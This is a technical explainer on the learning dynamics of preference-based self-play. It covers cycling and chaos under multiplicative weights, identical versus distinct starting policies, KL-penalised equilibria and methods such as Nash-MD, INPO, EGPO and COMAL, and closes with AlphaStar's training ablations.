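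In this version, all six pairs consist of two different moves, so two identical copies can't follow them. In continuous time, copies that start equal converge to the equilibrium because the product of the three probabilities keeps rising until each is 1/3. This benefit is fragile because, near the equilibrium, a difference between the copies grows at the same rate as a deviation they share shrinks. Two separately updated copies would eventually drift into the six-step cycle, but shared weights would prevent this by keeping them identical.

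This benefit doesn't arise in preference games, because they are zero-sum and the ln Z calculation applies to them. It matters in other kinds of self-play, where both players can gain at once.

Biggar and Papadimitriou give a general test for which cycles are stable. They follow the accumulated payoffs through one lap and write the result as a matrix, whose eigenvalues show whether nearby paths approach the cycle. A cycle passes the test for best-reply learning exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation. They also prove that if no player can gain by leaving a cycle, the cycle is stable and attracts every path that starts close enough. The one special case is a four-step cycle, which is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Its paths circle the equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors, and none of them attracts the others.

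### Predicting cycles from who beats whom

In symmetric zero-sum games, knowing which answer a judge prefers in each pair is largely enough to predict the outcome. This is useful because developers usually know these preferences better than how strong they are. Biggar and Shames draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair, and look for the smallest group of answers that no arrow leaves. Every answer in this group beats every answer outside it, so the group's total probability keeps rising. They proved that the mixtures of these answers form the game's only attractor, the smallest region that nearby policies reliably move toward, so the strength of the preferences doesn't affect which answers belong to it.

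Self-play converges if the group is a single answer. If the group contains three or more answers in a circle, the order of preferences narrows the outcome to that group but doesn't determine what happens within it. Changing how strongly the judge prefers one answer to another, without changing which one it prefers, leaves the attractor unchanged.

The group can include answers that eventually die out. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth move that beats rock but loses to paper and scissors, with all margins equal. The equilibrium doesn't use the new move, and in continuous time its probability eventually falls toward zero. But the arrows still connect it to the other three, because it wins whenever the policy is close to pure rock. An answer that seemed to have disappeared can therefore return for a while, and wider swings give it more time to grow.

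Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) extended part of this to a broad family of no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*. They draw an arrow from one combination of moves to another when the player who changes move benefits. If following the arrows can lead from any combination to any other, as in rock-paper-scissors, then no region smaller than the full set of policies attracts the players under any rule in the family.

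With more than two players, predicting stability from the order of preferences alone can give the wrong result. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game with three players and two moves each, in which no player can gain by switching from a combination of moves inside a certain set to one outside it. Players who mix their moves leave the set anyway. Near the centre of one of its faces, the third player gains by moving outside before the other two have shifted enough to make that unattractive. A developer therefore needs the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order to predict stability in such a game, and two reward schemes that rank every outcome identically can lead the same learners to behave differently.

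## Can an identical start make learning less stable?

An identical start can make learning less stable in some games where the players would do better by making different choices, which identical copies can never do. In these games, two copies that start with the same policy may oscillate forever or behave chaotically, while copies that start with slightly different policies settle within a few rounds. Preference games aren't of this kind, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

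### Two drivers and two routes

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), in *Family of Chaotic Maps from Game Theory*, studied a congestion game, in which players pay more for using something that others are also using. Think of two drivers who choose between two routes every morning. Route 1 costs a driver α if the other driver stays away and 2α if both take it. Route 2 costs β or 2β in the same way. If the second driver takes route 1 with probability y, the first driver's expected costs are

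route 1: α(1 + y)

route 2: β(2 − y)

As long as neither route costs twice as much as the other, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, called pure equilibria, the drivers always take different routes. In the mixed equilibrium, both drivers take route 1 with probability

b = (2β − α) / (α + β)

At that probability the routes take the same time on average, so neither driver gains by changing. If the routes are equally good, b is 1/2.

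Both drivers learn by multiplicative weights. Since a cost is a negative payoff, the rule multiplies each route's probability by exp(−η · cost) and rescales. Let x be the first driver's probability of taking route 1. An update multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by the exponential of −η times the difference between the two costs above. That difference equals (α + β)(y − b), so if a stands for η(α + β), the first driver's new probability is

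x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(y − b)))

The second driver's update is the same with x and y swapped. If the drivers start equal they stay equal, and a single formula describes them both:

f(x) = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b)))

The number a measures how aggressively the drivers learn. It grows with the step size and the costs. The formula always moves x down when route 1 is too crowded and up when it isn't crowded enough, but it can move x too far.

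Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, explain the problem with an extreme case in which both drivers start on route 1 and each switches to whichever route would have been better the day before. Both move to route 2, then both move back, and so on forever. Each driver reacts sensibly to the crowding, but because both switch at the same time, neither gains.

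### When the drivers start equal

Close to the mixed equilibrium, one update turns a small deviation e from b into about

(1 − a · b(1 − b)) · e

If a · b(1 − b) is between 1 and 2, the drivers overshoot b but end up closer to it than before. Above 2, they end up farther away on the other side, so the equilibrium repels equal drivers when a > 2/(b(1 − b)). This threshold is lowest, at 8, when the routes are equally good.

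For equally good routes, Chotibut and colleagues showed that equal drivers who use both routes converge to 1/2 when a is at most 8. When a is above 8, almost all of them end up in a two-step cycle. The only exceptions are starting points from which the drivers land exactly on 1/2.

Take a = 10. In the two-step cycle the probability jumps from x to 1 − x and back, which requires

ln(x / (1 − x)) = 5(x − 1/2)

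Besides 1/2, the solutions are about 0.145 and 0.855. Both drivers therefore take route 1 with probability 14.5% one day and 85.5% the next. Palaiopanos and colleagues had already proved that almost all equal starts lead to this cycle when a is 10.

The cycle leaves both drivers worse off than they would be at the mixed equilibrium. If α and β are both 1, a driver's expected delay is 1 plus the probability that the other driver is on the same route. That probability is about 75% in the cycle, so each driver's delay averages about 1.75. It would be 1.5 at the mixed equilibrium and 1 if the drivers took different routes.

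Even so, each driver's policy averages out to exactly the equilibrium policy. Chotibut and colleagues proved this for every a, every b between 0 and 1, and every equal start that uses both routes. After n rounds, the logarithm of the odds has changed by −a times the sum of all the deviations x − b. The probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, so this sum stays bounded and the average deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the average policy implies a cost of 1.5, while the drivers' actual cost is 1.75 because they crowd onto the same route on the same days.

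If one route is better than the other, so that b isn't 1/2, equal drivers can behave chaotically. Chotibut and colleagues prove this by finding a cycle of three steps. Suppose b is less than 1/2, and choose a starting point x that is below b but above 3b − 1. The first update raises x, almost to 1 if a is large enough. The first three probabilities then average more than b, so x is below its starting value after three updates. A known theorem guarantees a cycle of length three for any continuous map with a point that rises after one step but is below its starting value after three.

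Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a map with a three-step cycle has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points whose paths are chaotic in the sense that any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. The second example of Palaiopanos and colleagues has a = 24 and b = 3/4, which makes one route's cost 40% higher than the other's. One of its three-step cycles takes the probability of route 1 from about 42% to 99.9%, then to 83%, then back to 42%, with an average of 75%. The theorem guarantees that chaotic starting points exist, but not that they are common.

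All of this happens only with large steps. When α and β are both 1, a exceeds 8 only if η exceeds 4, which is large for theoretical work, although SPPO nominally uses 1,000.

Convergence also depends on the exact form of the rule. A close relative of multiplicative weights multiplies each probability by 1 − ε · cost instead of an exponential, and textbooks treat the two as nearly interchangeable. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that this linear version converges in every congestion game, with any number of players, even if they have different constant learning rates. Their proof uses the game's potential, a single quantity that falls whenever one player reduces its own cost. Under the linear rule, the expected potential falls in every round. With the same costs and learning rate that produced the two-step cycle, equal drivers now converge to 1/2. Each driver's cost is still 1.5, because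 no learning rule of this kind can send identical drivers down different routes.

### When they start slightly apart

The effect of a small difference is easiest to see in the logarithm of the odds. In each round, the first driver's log-odds fall by a(y − b) and the second driver's fall by a(x − b). Subtracting one from the other gives

new gap = old gap + a(x − y)

If the first driver is more likely to take route 1, x − y is positive and grows in every round, whatever the values of a and b. A driver who uses route 1 slightly more makes it slightly less attractive to the other driver, who then uses it less.

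The table tracks the probability of taking route 1 for equal drivers who start at 60%, and for a pair in which the first driver starts at 60.1% instead, with a = 10 and b = 1/2.

| Round | Equal start, both drivers | Unequal start, first driver | Unequal start, second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.1% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 25.2% | 22.6% |
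| 4 | 81.0% | 83.9% | 77.7% |
| 5 | 16.1% | 24.7% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 85.1% | 94.5% | 59.5% |
| 7 | 14.6% | 86.9% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 85.5% | 99.9% | 0.04% |

For the first four rounds, the unequal drivers swing back and forth between routes together, much like the equal ones. By round 8, each unequal driver has a route almost to itself, at a cost of just over 1, while the equal drivers are still swinging together.

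Chotibut and colleagues proved that every unequal start ends in a pure equilibrium, where the driver who was initially more likely to take route 1 gets it. The diagonal, where both drivers have the same probabilities, is repelling. Near the two-step cycle, a small gap between the drivers' log-odds grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round, so even a difference of one in a million becomes large in fewer than 20 rounds. Once the drivers are on opposite sides of b, each pushes the other further toward a different route until they converge.

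So in this game the equal start causes the instability. The step size contributes, but the same step size does no lasting harm when the drivers start unequal. Letting the drivers take turns also helps, because it separates them immediately. If both start at 60% and the first driver updates alone, it moves to 35.6%. The second driver then moves to 86.4%, and the first driver moves to 1.4% on its next update.

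Two copies that start out identical but are stored separately and learn from different samples would soon drift apart and solve the game. Copies that share weights could never drift apart, so the same arrangement that prevents drift in a preference game would keep these drivers in their cycle.

The main limit of this result is that the congestion game isn't zero-sum. Both drivers gain by separating, and the learning rule leads them to do so. In a preference game, payoffs don't push the copies apart in the same way. Near an equilibrium that uses every answer, with small steps, a slight difference between two copies circulates without growing or shrinking, so breaking the symmetry doesn't stop the recurrence in rock-paper-scissors. A symmetric zero-sum game also always has an equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, so identical players lose nothing by staying identical, whereas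 the best equilibria of the congestion game require the players to differ.

### Chaos without large steps

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, give an example of chaos from equal starts that doesn't depend on large steps. They took a three-agent system already known to be chaotic and added a clone of each agent. Each of the six agents has two options, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with others. In continuous time, the six-agent game is also chaotic if every agent starts with the same policy as its clone, but the agents' average policies converge to an equilibrium.

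The symmetric states are unstable here too, but a small difference between clones has a worse result than in the congestion game. In simulations, tiny random differences grew exponentially and ended the chaos, but the agents then fell into cycles in which some of them always chose the same option. The exact differences determined which cycle they reached. Nudging one copy can therefore show that a symmetric state is unstable, but it doesn't always lead to an equilibrium.

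### Zero-sum problems that copies can't solve quickly

The congestion game does not show whether equal starts can cause similar trouble in zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) shows a limit on what identical learners can do in min-max problems, a broader class of zero-sum problems. One player chooses p to make a function F(p, q) small, and the other chooses q to make it large. In the plain preference game, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but here F can be any smooth function.

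For such functions a full equilibrium may not exist, so researchers look for a first-order equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither player can improve by more than a small amount ε, judging by the slope of F. The theorem covers deterministic algorithms in which both players start with the same policy, see the slope with respect to their own choices, and apply the same rule at the same time. Examples include gradient descent-ascent, in which each player follows its own slope, and the optimistic version of multiplicative weights. The theorem doesn't cover alternating updates, because updating one player first makes their policies differ.

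Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm of this kind can reach a first-order equilibrium in polynomial time on every problem when ε must be as small as 1/nᶜ, where n is the number of variables and c is a positive constant. P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, but it may lie at the end of an extremely long path. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in PPAD are not in P.

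The proof hides another game inside a zero-sum problem. Take any symmetric two-player game, zero-sum or not, and let R be its payoff table. Let Rᵀ be the same table with rows and columns swapped, and define

A = (R + Rᵀ)/2 and C = (R − Rᵀ)/2

F(p, q) = ½ q·Aq − ½ p·Ap + q·Cp

Swapping p and q changes the sign of F, so the problem is symmetric and zero-sum. When the players are identical, the gradient of each player's payoff is Ap + Cp = Rp, which lists the payoff each option would earn against p in the original game. Identical players therefore behave as if they were playing the original game, and they can only settle at one of its symmetric equilibria. Finding such an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Identical players stay identical by the same induction as before, so an algorithm that always brought them to a first-order equilibrium quickly would solve every problem in PPAD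 quickly.

The congestion game can serve as an example. If R contains its costs with a minus sign, equal players who apply multiplicative weights to their slopes follow exactly the map f, with the same cycles and chaos. So a zero-sum problem with curved payoffs can produce these dynamics too. But with only two routes, each player's slope turns out to depend only on its own policy. Players who start apart then follow f separately, and both keep oscillating. Being unequal rescues the drivers only in the original game, where they can both gain from it. (This particular zero-sum problem is easy to solve with smaller steps. The theorem's hard cases come from games with many options.)

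When Anagnostides and colleagues published their theorem, it was still possible that players who started apart could do better, though the same paper gave some reason for doubt. A symmetric min-max problem may have no equilibrium in which the players clearly differ, and deciding whether it has one is NP-hard, so it is probably even harder than the problems in PPAD.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, then proved that finding a first-order equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every algorithm, including those whose players start from different points, so the difficulty is not specific to copies. They contrast this with minimising a single function, where each step of gradient descent can lower the function's value, giving a measure of progress that two opposed players don't share.

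Two later results strengthened the case. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved without assuming anything about PPAD that an algorithm that can only query the values and slopes of F may need exponentially many queries. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found that even if each player controls a single number, the number of queries a deterministic algorithm needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε, so a hundred times the accuracy takes at least ten times as many queries.

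The plain preference game is still computationally easy, because linear programming finds an exact equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of options in polynomial time. But Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved that finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-complete when two teams of two players compete and teammates choose independently. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, independently proved that min-max problems are hard even for functions whose most complicated terms are products of two variables.

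Language models may fall on the hard side of this line, because training adjusts a network's parameters instead of setting the probability of each answer directly. A win rate that is linear in the probabilities can curve in complicated ways as a function of the parameters. But the theorems are about the worst case, and an algorithm that fails on their hard examples may still work well on the problems developers care about. Those examples build logic circuits or other difficult games into the payoffs, and there is no particular reason to expect a judge and a pretrained network to produce such payoffs. The theorems also limit only how quickly an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and they don't imply that copies of a model will cycle.

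## Does a penalty for leaving the pretrained model stop the cycling?

A penalty stops the cycling if it is strong enough for the size of the training steps. The policy then settles between the equilibrium and the pretrained model, where some opponents beat it well over half the time. Several newer methods avoid this problem, but their guarantees assume much more exact updates than language-model training provides.

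Starting at the pretrained model is different from penalizing the policy for leaving it. Plain multiplicative weights can start there, but nothing pulls the policy back once it leaves, so it cycles when preferences are circular. A penalty pulls the policy back toward the pretrained model at every update, wherever the run began.

### The penalised game

Munos and colleagues put the penalty into the preference game itself. Each player pays for its own distance from a reference policy μ, and τ sets the price:

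J_τ(π₁, π₂) = J(π₁, π₂) − τ · KL(π₁‖μ) + τ · KL(π₂‖μ)

The second player's penalty has a plus sign because its cost is the first player's gain, so the game is still symmetric and zero-sum. Munos and colleagues proved that it has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy, π_τ. That policy satisfies

π_τ(y) = μ(y) · exp( P(y beats π_τ) / τ ) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities. The penalised equilibrium therefore takes the reference's probabilities and raises those of answers that often beat π_τ. A large τ keeps it close to the reference, and a small τ lets the judge's preferences dominate.

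Munos and colleagues introduced the penalty for cases where the preference model is most accurate on answers like the reference model's, or where developers need to stay close to a policy they know is safe. They did not introduce it to stop cycling.

### Why the path turns inward

In continuous time, the logarithm of each answer's probability now changes at the rate

P(y beats π) − τ · log( π(y) / μ(y) )

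plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The distance KL(π_τ‖π) from the penalised equilibrium then changes at the rate

−τ · [ KL(π_τ‖π) + KL(π‖π_τ) ]

The judge's preferences are antisymmetric, so they cancel out of this expression and leave only the penalty term. The same cancellation is why the unpenalised policy circled at a constant distance. For any positive τ, the rate is negative everywhere except at π_τ, so the policy spirals in toward π_τ.

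This argument also applies to players that aren't copies. If the penalty applies to each of two separately updated players, the sum of their distances from π_τ shrinks in the same way, so players that have moved apart come back together. Any reference policy that gives every answer some probability would also stop the cycling, so the reference doesn't have to be the pretrained model. This kind of stability therefore doesn't depend on a common origin.

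With steps of ordinary size, the update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y beats πₜ) )

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". The outward push from the previous calculations is still there, and for small steps it is proportional to η². The inward pull is proportional to ητ, so it wins only if the step is small enough relative to the penalty.

In Theorem 2 of their paper on COMAL, Liu and colleagues prove that if the step size η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), where τ is the strength of the penalty, the bound on the distance to the penalised equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ητ/2 with every update. At the largest allowed step, the bound halves in about 70 updates when τ is 0.1 and in about 6,900 when τ is 0.01. For small τ the largest step is about 2τ, so making the penalty ten times weaker makes the guaranteed convergence about a hundred times slower.

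The theorem covers every preference game, so it is cautious for any particular one. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, each update near the equilibrium multiplies the KL divergence by about

(1 − ητ)² + η²/12

With τ at 0.1 and the largest step the theorem allows, the divergence halves in about 19 updates instead of 70. The formula also shows that when η is 1, the penalty is too weak unless τ is above about 0.043. Below that, the policy moves away from the equilibrium and never settles, although the penalty still keeps it from reaching pure rock or pure paper.

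### What the penalty costs

Suppose the reference in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each. A win counts as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0, and τ is 0.5. The penalised equilibrium is then about 73% rock, 21% paper and 6% scissors.

To check this, we can start from the win rates against that policy, which are about 43% for rock, 83% for paper and 24% for scissors. Dividing by τ doubles these numbers. Multiplying the reference's probabilities by the exponentials of the doubled numbers gives about 1.88, 0.53 and 0.16, and rescaling these to sum to 1 returns the same policy. Training has converged, but the policy is barely harder to beat than the reference. An opponent who always plays paper wins about 83% of the time against it, compared with 85% against the reference.

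A weaker penalty gives a better policy but takes longer:

| τ | Rock, paper, scissors at the penalised equilibrium | Best opponent's win rate | Updates for the Theorem 2 bound to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73%, 21%, 6% | 83% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 39%, 42%, 19% | 60% | 70 |
| 0.01 | 33%, 35%, 32% | 51% | 6,900 |

According to *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026), the new resting point depends on the original equilibrium, the reference and the penalty strength τ. If the reference is already an equilibrium, the penalty adds no exploitability. Otherwise, as *The Harder Path* (2026) explains, a larger penalty speeds up convergence, but the exploitability of the result can be as large as a constant times τ.

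That constant can be large for a language model. An opponent π can beat the penalised equilibrium at most 1/2 + τ · KL(π‖μ) of the time, which follows from the equilibrium's definition. Suppose the opponent always gives the same 300-token answer, and the reference model gives each token a probability of about 1/2. The KL divergence is then about 208, so even with τ at 0.001 the bound allows the opponent to win 71% of the time.

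Losing to answers far from the reference may not matter much if the judge is unreliable on them. But a developer who wants the 50% guarantee doesn't get it from a penalised equilibrium.

### Four methods for the penalised game

Nash-MD, INPO and EGPO all use the update above, except that the opponent they score answers against depends on the method and is not always πₜ. The table lists each method's opponent and a bound on the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium after T exact updates.

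| Method | Opponent in round t | Proved bound on the last policy's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | A blend of the current policy and the reference | 8 / (τ²(T + 1)), with shrinking steps |
| INPO | The current policy | 32C² / (τ²(T + 1)), with shrinking steps |
| EGPO | A trial update of the current policy | Initial distance × (1 − ητ)^T, with a fixed step |

Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, blends the current policy πₜ with the reference model μ in proportion to πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size and τ is the penalty strength. The policy plays against this blend and takes an ordinary multiplicative-weights step from it. With τ at 0.1 and a decreasing step size, the bound on the policy's distance from the penalized game's equilibrium takes about 80,000 updates to fall to 0.01. A fixed step size shrinks the distance faster at first, but the guarantee then stops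 improving at about 2η/τ. The bound doesn't get worse when the reference gives some answers tiny probabilities, which is useful for language models. It assumes exact win rates and a separately adjustable probability for every answer.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces INPO, a plain form of self-play in which the opponent is the current policy. Its practical contribution is a training loss that needs only the judge's choice between two sampled answers, with no estimate of how often each would win. Zhang and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss exactly gives the update above. Theorem 2 therefore also applies to that update, and it guarantees faster convergence with a fixed step size.

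The constant C in INPO's bound comes from the assumption that no answer's probability moves too far from its reference value during training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) object in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that Zhang and colleagues didn't verify this assumption and that doing so isn't straightforward. For exact updates that start at the reference, however, the assumption holds with C equal to 1. Each update averages the previous log-ratios with win rates divided by τ, and win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the logarithm of π(y)/μ(y) stays between −1/τ and 1/τ. The objection still applies to updates that a neural network only approximates.

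EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, computes each update twice. The first pass produces a trial policy. The second starts again from the original policy but scores the answers against the trial policy, so the learner responds to an estimate of its opponent's next policy. The guarantee holds from any starting policy, so it again depends on the penalty rather than on where training starts. In their simulations on small games, EGPO's advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty they tried. With stronger penalties, the plain update did about as well.

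The theorem limits EGPO's step size to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible answers. A language model has so many possible answers that this limit is practically zero. The training loss also requires sampling uniformly from all possible answers. Most of those would be meaningless, so Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current model with settings that make its output more varied.

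Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, add a penalty of the developer's choice to the loss from SPPO, the unpenalised method described earlier. They do this because a small judge model may be wrong about unusual answers. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with that penalty if the step is small enough and the penalty curves at least as strongly as KL(π‖μ) does.

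The reversed divergence, KL(μ‖π), fails this condition. Tang and colleagues wanted to use it because it shortened answers, so they combined it with the standard divergence, and the combination can satisfy the condition. Their proof also assumes that answers sampled at the start of a round still represent the policy while training changes it. This assumption becomes less accurate the longer each round lasts.

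### Moving the reference

COMAL reaches the equilibrium of the unpenalised game by solving a series of penalised games. It starts with the initial model as the reference and trains until the policy reaches the penalised equilibrium. That policy then becomes the reference for the next round, so the penalty pulls toward the initial model only in the first round.

The condition for a penalised equilibrium shows why this works. With πₜ as the reference, the next policy satisfies

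πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp( P(y beats πₜ₊₁) / τ )

This is a multiplicative-weights step of size 1/τ, except that it scores answers against the new policy instead of the old one. That difference reverses the outward drift. If π* is an equilibrium of the original game, it wins at least half the time against πₜ₊₁, and it follows that

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π*‖πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ)

Every round that changes the policy therefore brings it closer to equilibrium. An ordinary step moved it farther away by ln Z.

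In the rock-paper-scissors example, with the 80/10/10 reference and τ = 0.5, the best opponent wins 85% of the time at the start, 83% after one round and 76% after two. Near the equilibrium, each round removes about a quarter of the remaining divergence. With τ = 0.1, each round would remove about 89% but would take many more updates to solve.

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues guarantees that COMAL's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game, even if the penalty strength τ stays fixed at any positive value. The theorem assumes that COMAL solves every round exactly and that some equilibrium gives nonzero probability to every answer the initial model can give. It gives no bound on the number of rounds needed.

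Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, use the same outer loop and call the reference a magnet. Within a round, their update is

πₖ₊₁(y) ∝ [ πₖ(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y beats πₖ) ) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

This is INPO's update written differently, with a step size of η/(1 + ητ). If η is small enough relative to τ, each update multiplies the bound on the distance to the penalised equilibrium by 1/(1 + ητ). Wang and colleagues prove that the successive penalised equilibria converge to an equilibrium of the original game, assuming only that the first reference gives every answer a nonzero probability. They also extend the analysis to rounds solved approximately.

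*NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on games with hidden information, uses a similar technique called Regularized Nash Dynamics, which subtracts the penalty from the players' rewards and periodically resets the reference. According to the paper, keeping the reference fixed leaves exploitability above zero however long training lasts.

### Doing without the pull

Optimistic multiplicative weights has no reference at all. Chen and colleagues write it as two steps, which in the notation used here are

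πₜ₊½(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp( η · P(y beats πₜ₋½) )

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp( η · P(y beats πₜ₊½) )

The first step of the optimistic rule predicts the next policy by reusing the previous round's win rates, which takes little compute. The second step scores answers against that prediction. COMAL scores answers against the actual next policy, which takes a whole round of training to find.

The proof holds for any η below 1 in a preference game. It guarantees fast convergence after an initial phase if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. That phase may be very long, because the proved upper bound on its length grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. For 100 equally likely answers, this factor alone is a trillion. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose.

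The experiments compared the methods on randomly generated games, with 10 options when the policy was a simple table and 100 when it was a small neural network. The optimistic rule kept approaching equilibrium, while the penalised methods, with τ at 0.001, stopped short of it, at a distance related to the penalty. The optimistic rule was not tested on a language model because of a lack of computing resources.

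*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* describes another rule, Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, that converges in zero-sum games without a penalty or optimism. Unlike multiplicative weights, it can also bring back an answer whose probability has fallen to zero.

The reduction by Cai and colleagues, in which the players use the running average of a hidden learner's policies, doesn't need a penalty either. If ūₜ lists the payoffs observed in round t, the payoffs the hidden learner would have received are

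uₜ = t · ūₜ − (t − 1) · ūₜ₋₁

When the hidden learner applies optimistic multiplicative weights to these payoffs with a step of 1/2, the bound guarantees that after about 220 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, no opponent wins more than 51% of the time. Under ordinary multiplicative weights, the guarantee for the average took about 44,000 rounds.

The reduction only works if payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so it can't be combined with a KL penalty, which isn't linear. It also magnifies errors, because the formula multiplies any error in ūₜ by t. Cai and colleagues have a version that learns from sampled outcomes, but to keep the errors small it has to play each policy at least t⁴ times in phase t. In phase 220, that is more than two billion games.

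### Exact updates and full support

Most of these guarantees assume exact win rates for every possible answer, which a few sampled comparisons can't provide. Zhou and colleagues allow for noisy estimates, which add 4σ² · log(3n)/τ to their bound on the distance, where n is the number of answers and σ² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. With three answers, τ at 0.1 and one comparison behind each estimate, the added term is about 22, which is far too large for the bound to be informative. Reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 2,200 comparisons per answer for every estimate.

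Sampling can also miss good answers altogether. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a problem on which the number of sampled comparisons INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ. With τ at 0.01, INPO can use about nine billion comparisons and still have at least a 50% chance of making no real progress. With τ at 0.1, the same formula gives a minimum too small to be informative.

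This worst case depends on how rarely the current policy produces the answers that matter. INPO only compares answers that its own policy generates, so it cannot learn about an answer it almost never gives. Nan and colleagues add a second policy that looks for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game, and prove that this removes the exponential growth in the data needed. A weak penalty therefore slows convergence and can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

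Methods that minimise a separate loss in every round can also fail when each round is solved only approximately. In tests by Chen and colleagues, these methods, including SPPO and Magnetic Preference Optimization, did not converge with ten optimisation steps per round. More steps might have helped, but these methods were already taking 3 to 10 times as long as the others.

Published settings are also far outside the range that the theorems cover. Liu and colleagues trained a language model with INPO using, in one setting, a step size η of 500 and τ of about 0.0007, for which Theorem 2 would allow a step of only about 0.0013. As with SPPO, the real updates were presumably much smaller than the nominal step, but the theorem doesn't cover inexact updates. A KL penalty in a training script is therefore not enough to show that the run will converge.

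The assumption that an equilibrium has full support, meaning that it uses every answer, matters only for some of the methods. Penalised equilibria satisfy it automatically, because they give some probability to everything the reference model can produce. The optimistic rule and COMAL's Theorem 1 need the original game to have such an equilibrium. Strictly speaking, this is false for language models, because they give at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text, including nonsense that loses to every sensible answer and that no equilibrium would use.

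The lack of full support is less serious for COMAL than for the optimistic rule. The inequality showing that each round moves closer to equilibrium holds without full support, and Wang and colleagues' theorem covers the same outer loop without that assumption. For the optimistic rule, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that assumes a unique equilibrium instead of full support, but its bounds on the initial phase and the speed of convergence are exponentially worse.

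## What happened when game-playing agents trained from a common start?

Starting from a common policy made game-playing agents much stronger, but agents trained by plain self-play still lost to their own earlier versions. The best-known results date from 2019 and 2020. Later work, mostly on the board game Go, found that an agent can improve throughout training, beat every human, and still lose almost every game to an opponent that plays badly.

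### AlphaStar

AlphaStar, built by the AI company DeepMind, plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. It reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Training began with imitation. For each of the game's three races (the sides a player can choose), a network learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games, and then from 16,000 games won by very strong players. The resulting policies already outranked 84% of human players.

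Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every agent started with the parameters of the imitation policy for its race, and a KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from that policy. DeepMind (2019) confirms that no agents from earlier experiments joined the run. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the shared start and the penalty each contributed to AlphaStar. On their Elo scale, where higher means stronger, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

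| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following sampled human strategies | 1,540 |

Starting from the imitation policy was essential, but reinforcement learning from there added only 84 points without the penalty. Including the penalty added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the human data keeps a wide variety of playing styles in use during training. The test measured strength, so it doesn't show whether the penalty also reduced cycling.

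Another experiment varied the opponents. It used one map, one race on both sides and ten billion steps of training. For each version of the agent, the researchers took its lowest win rate against any earlier version, then averaged these rates over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| The current agent itself (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
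| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
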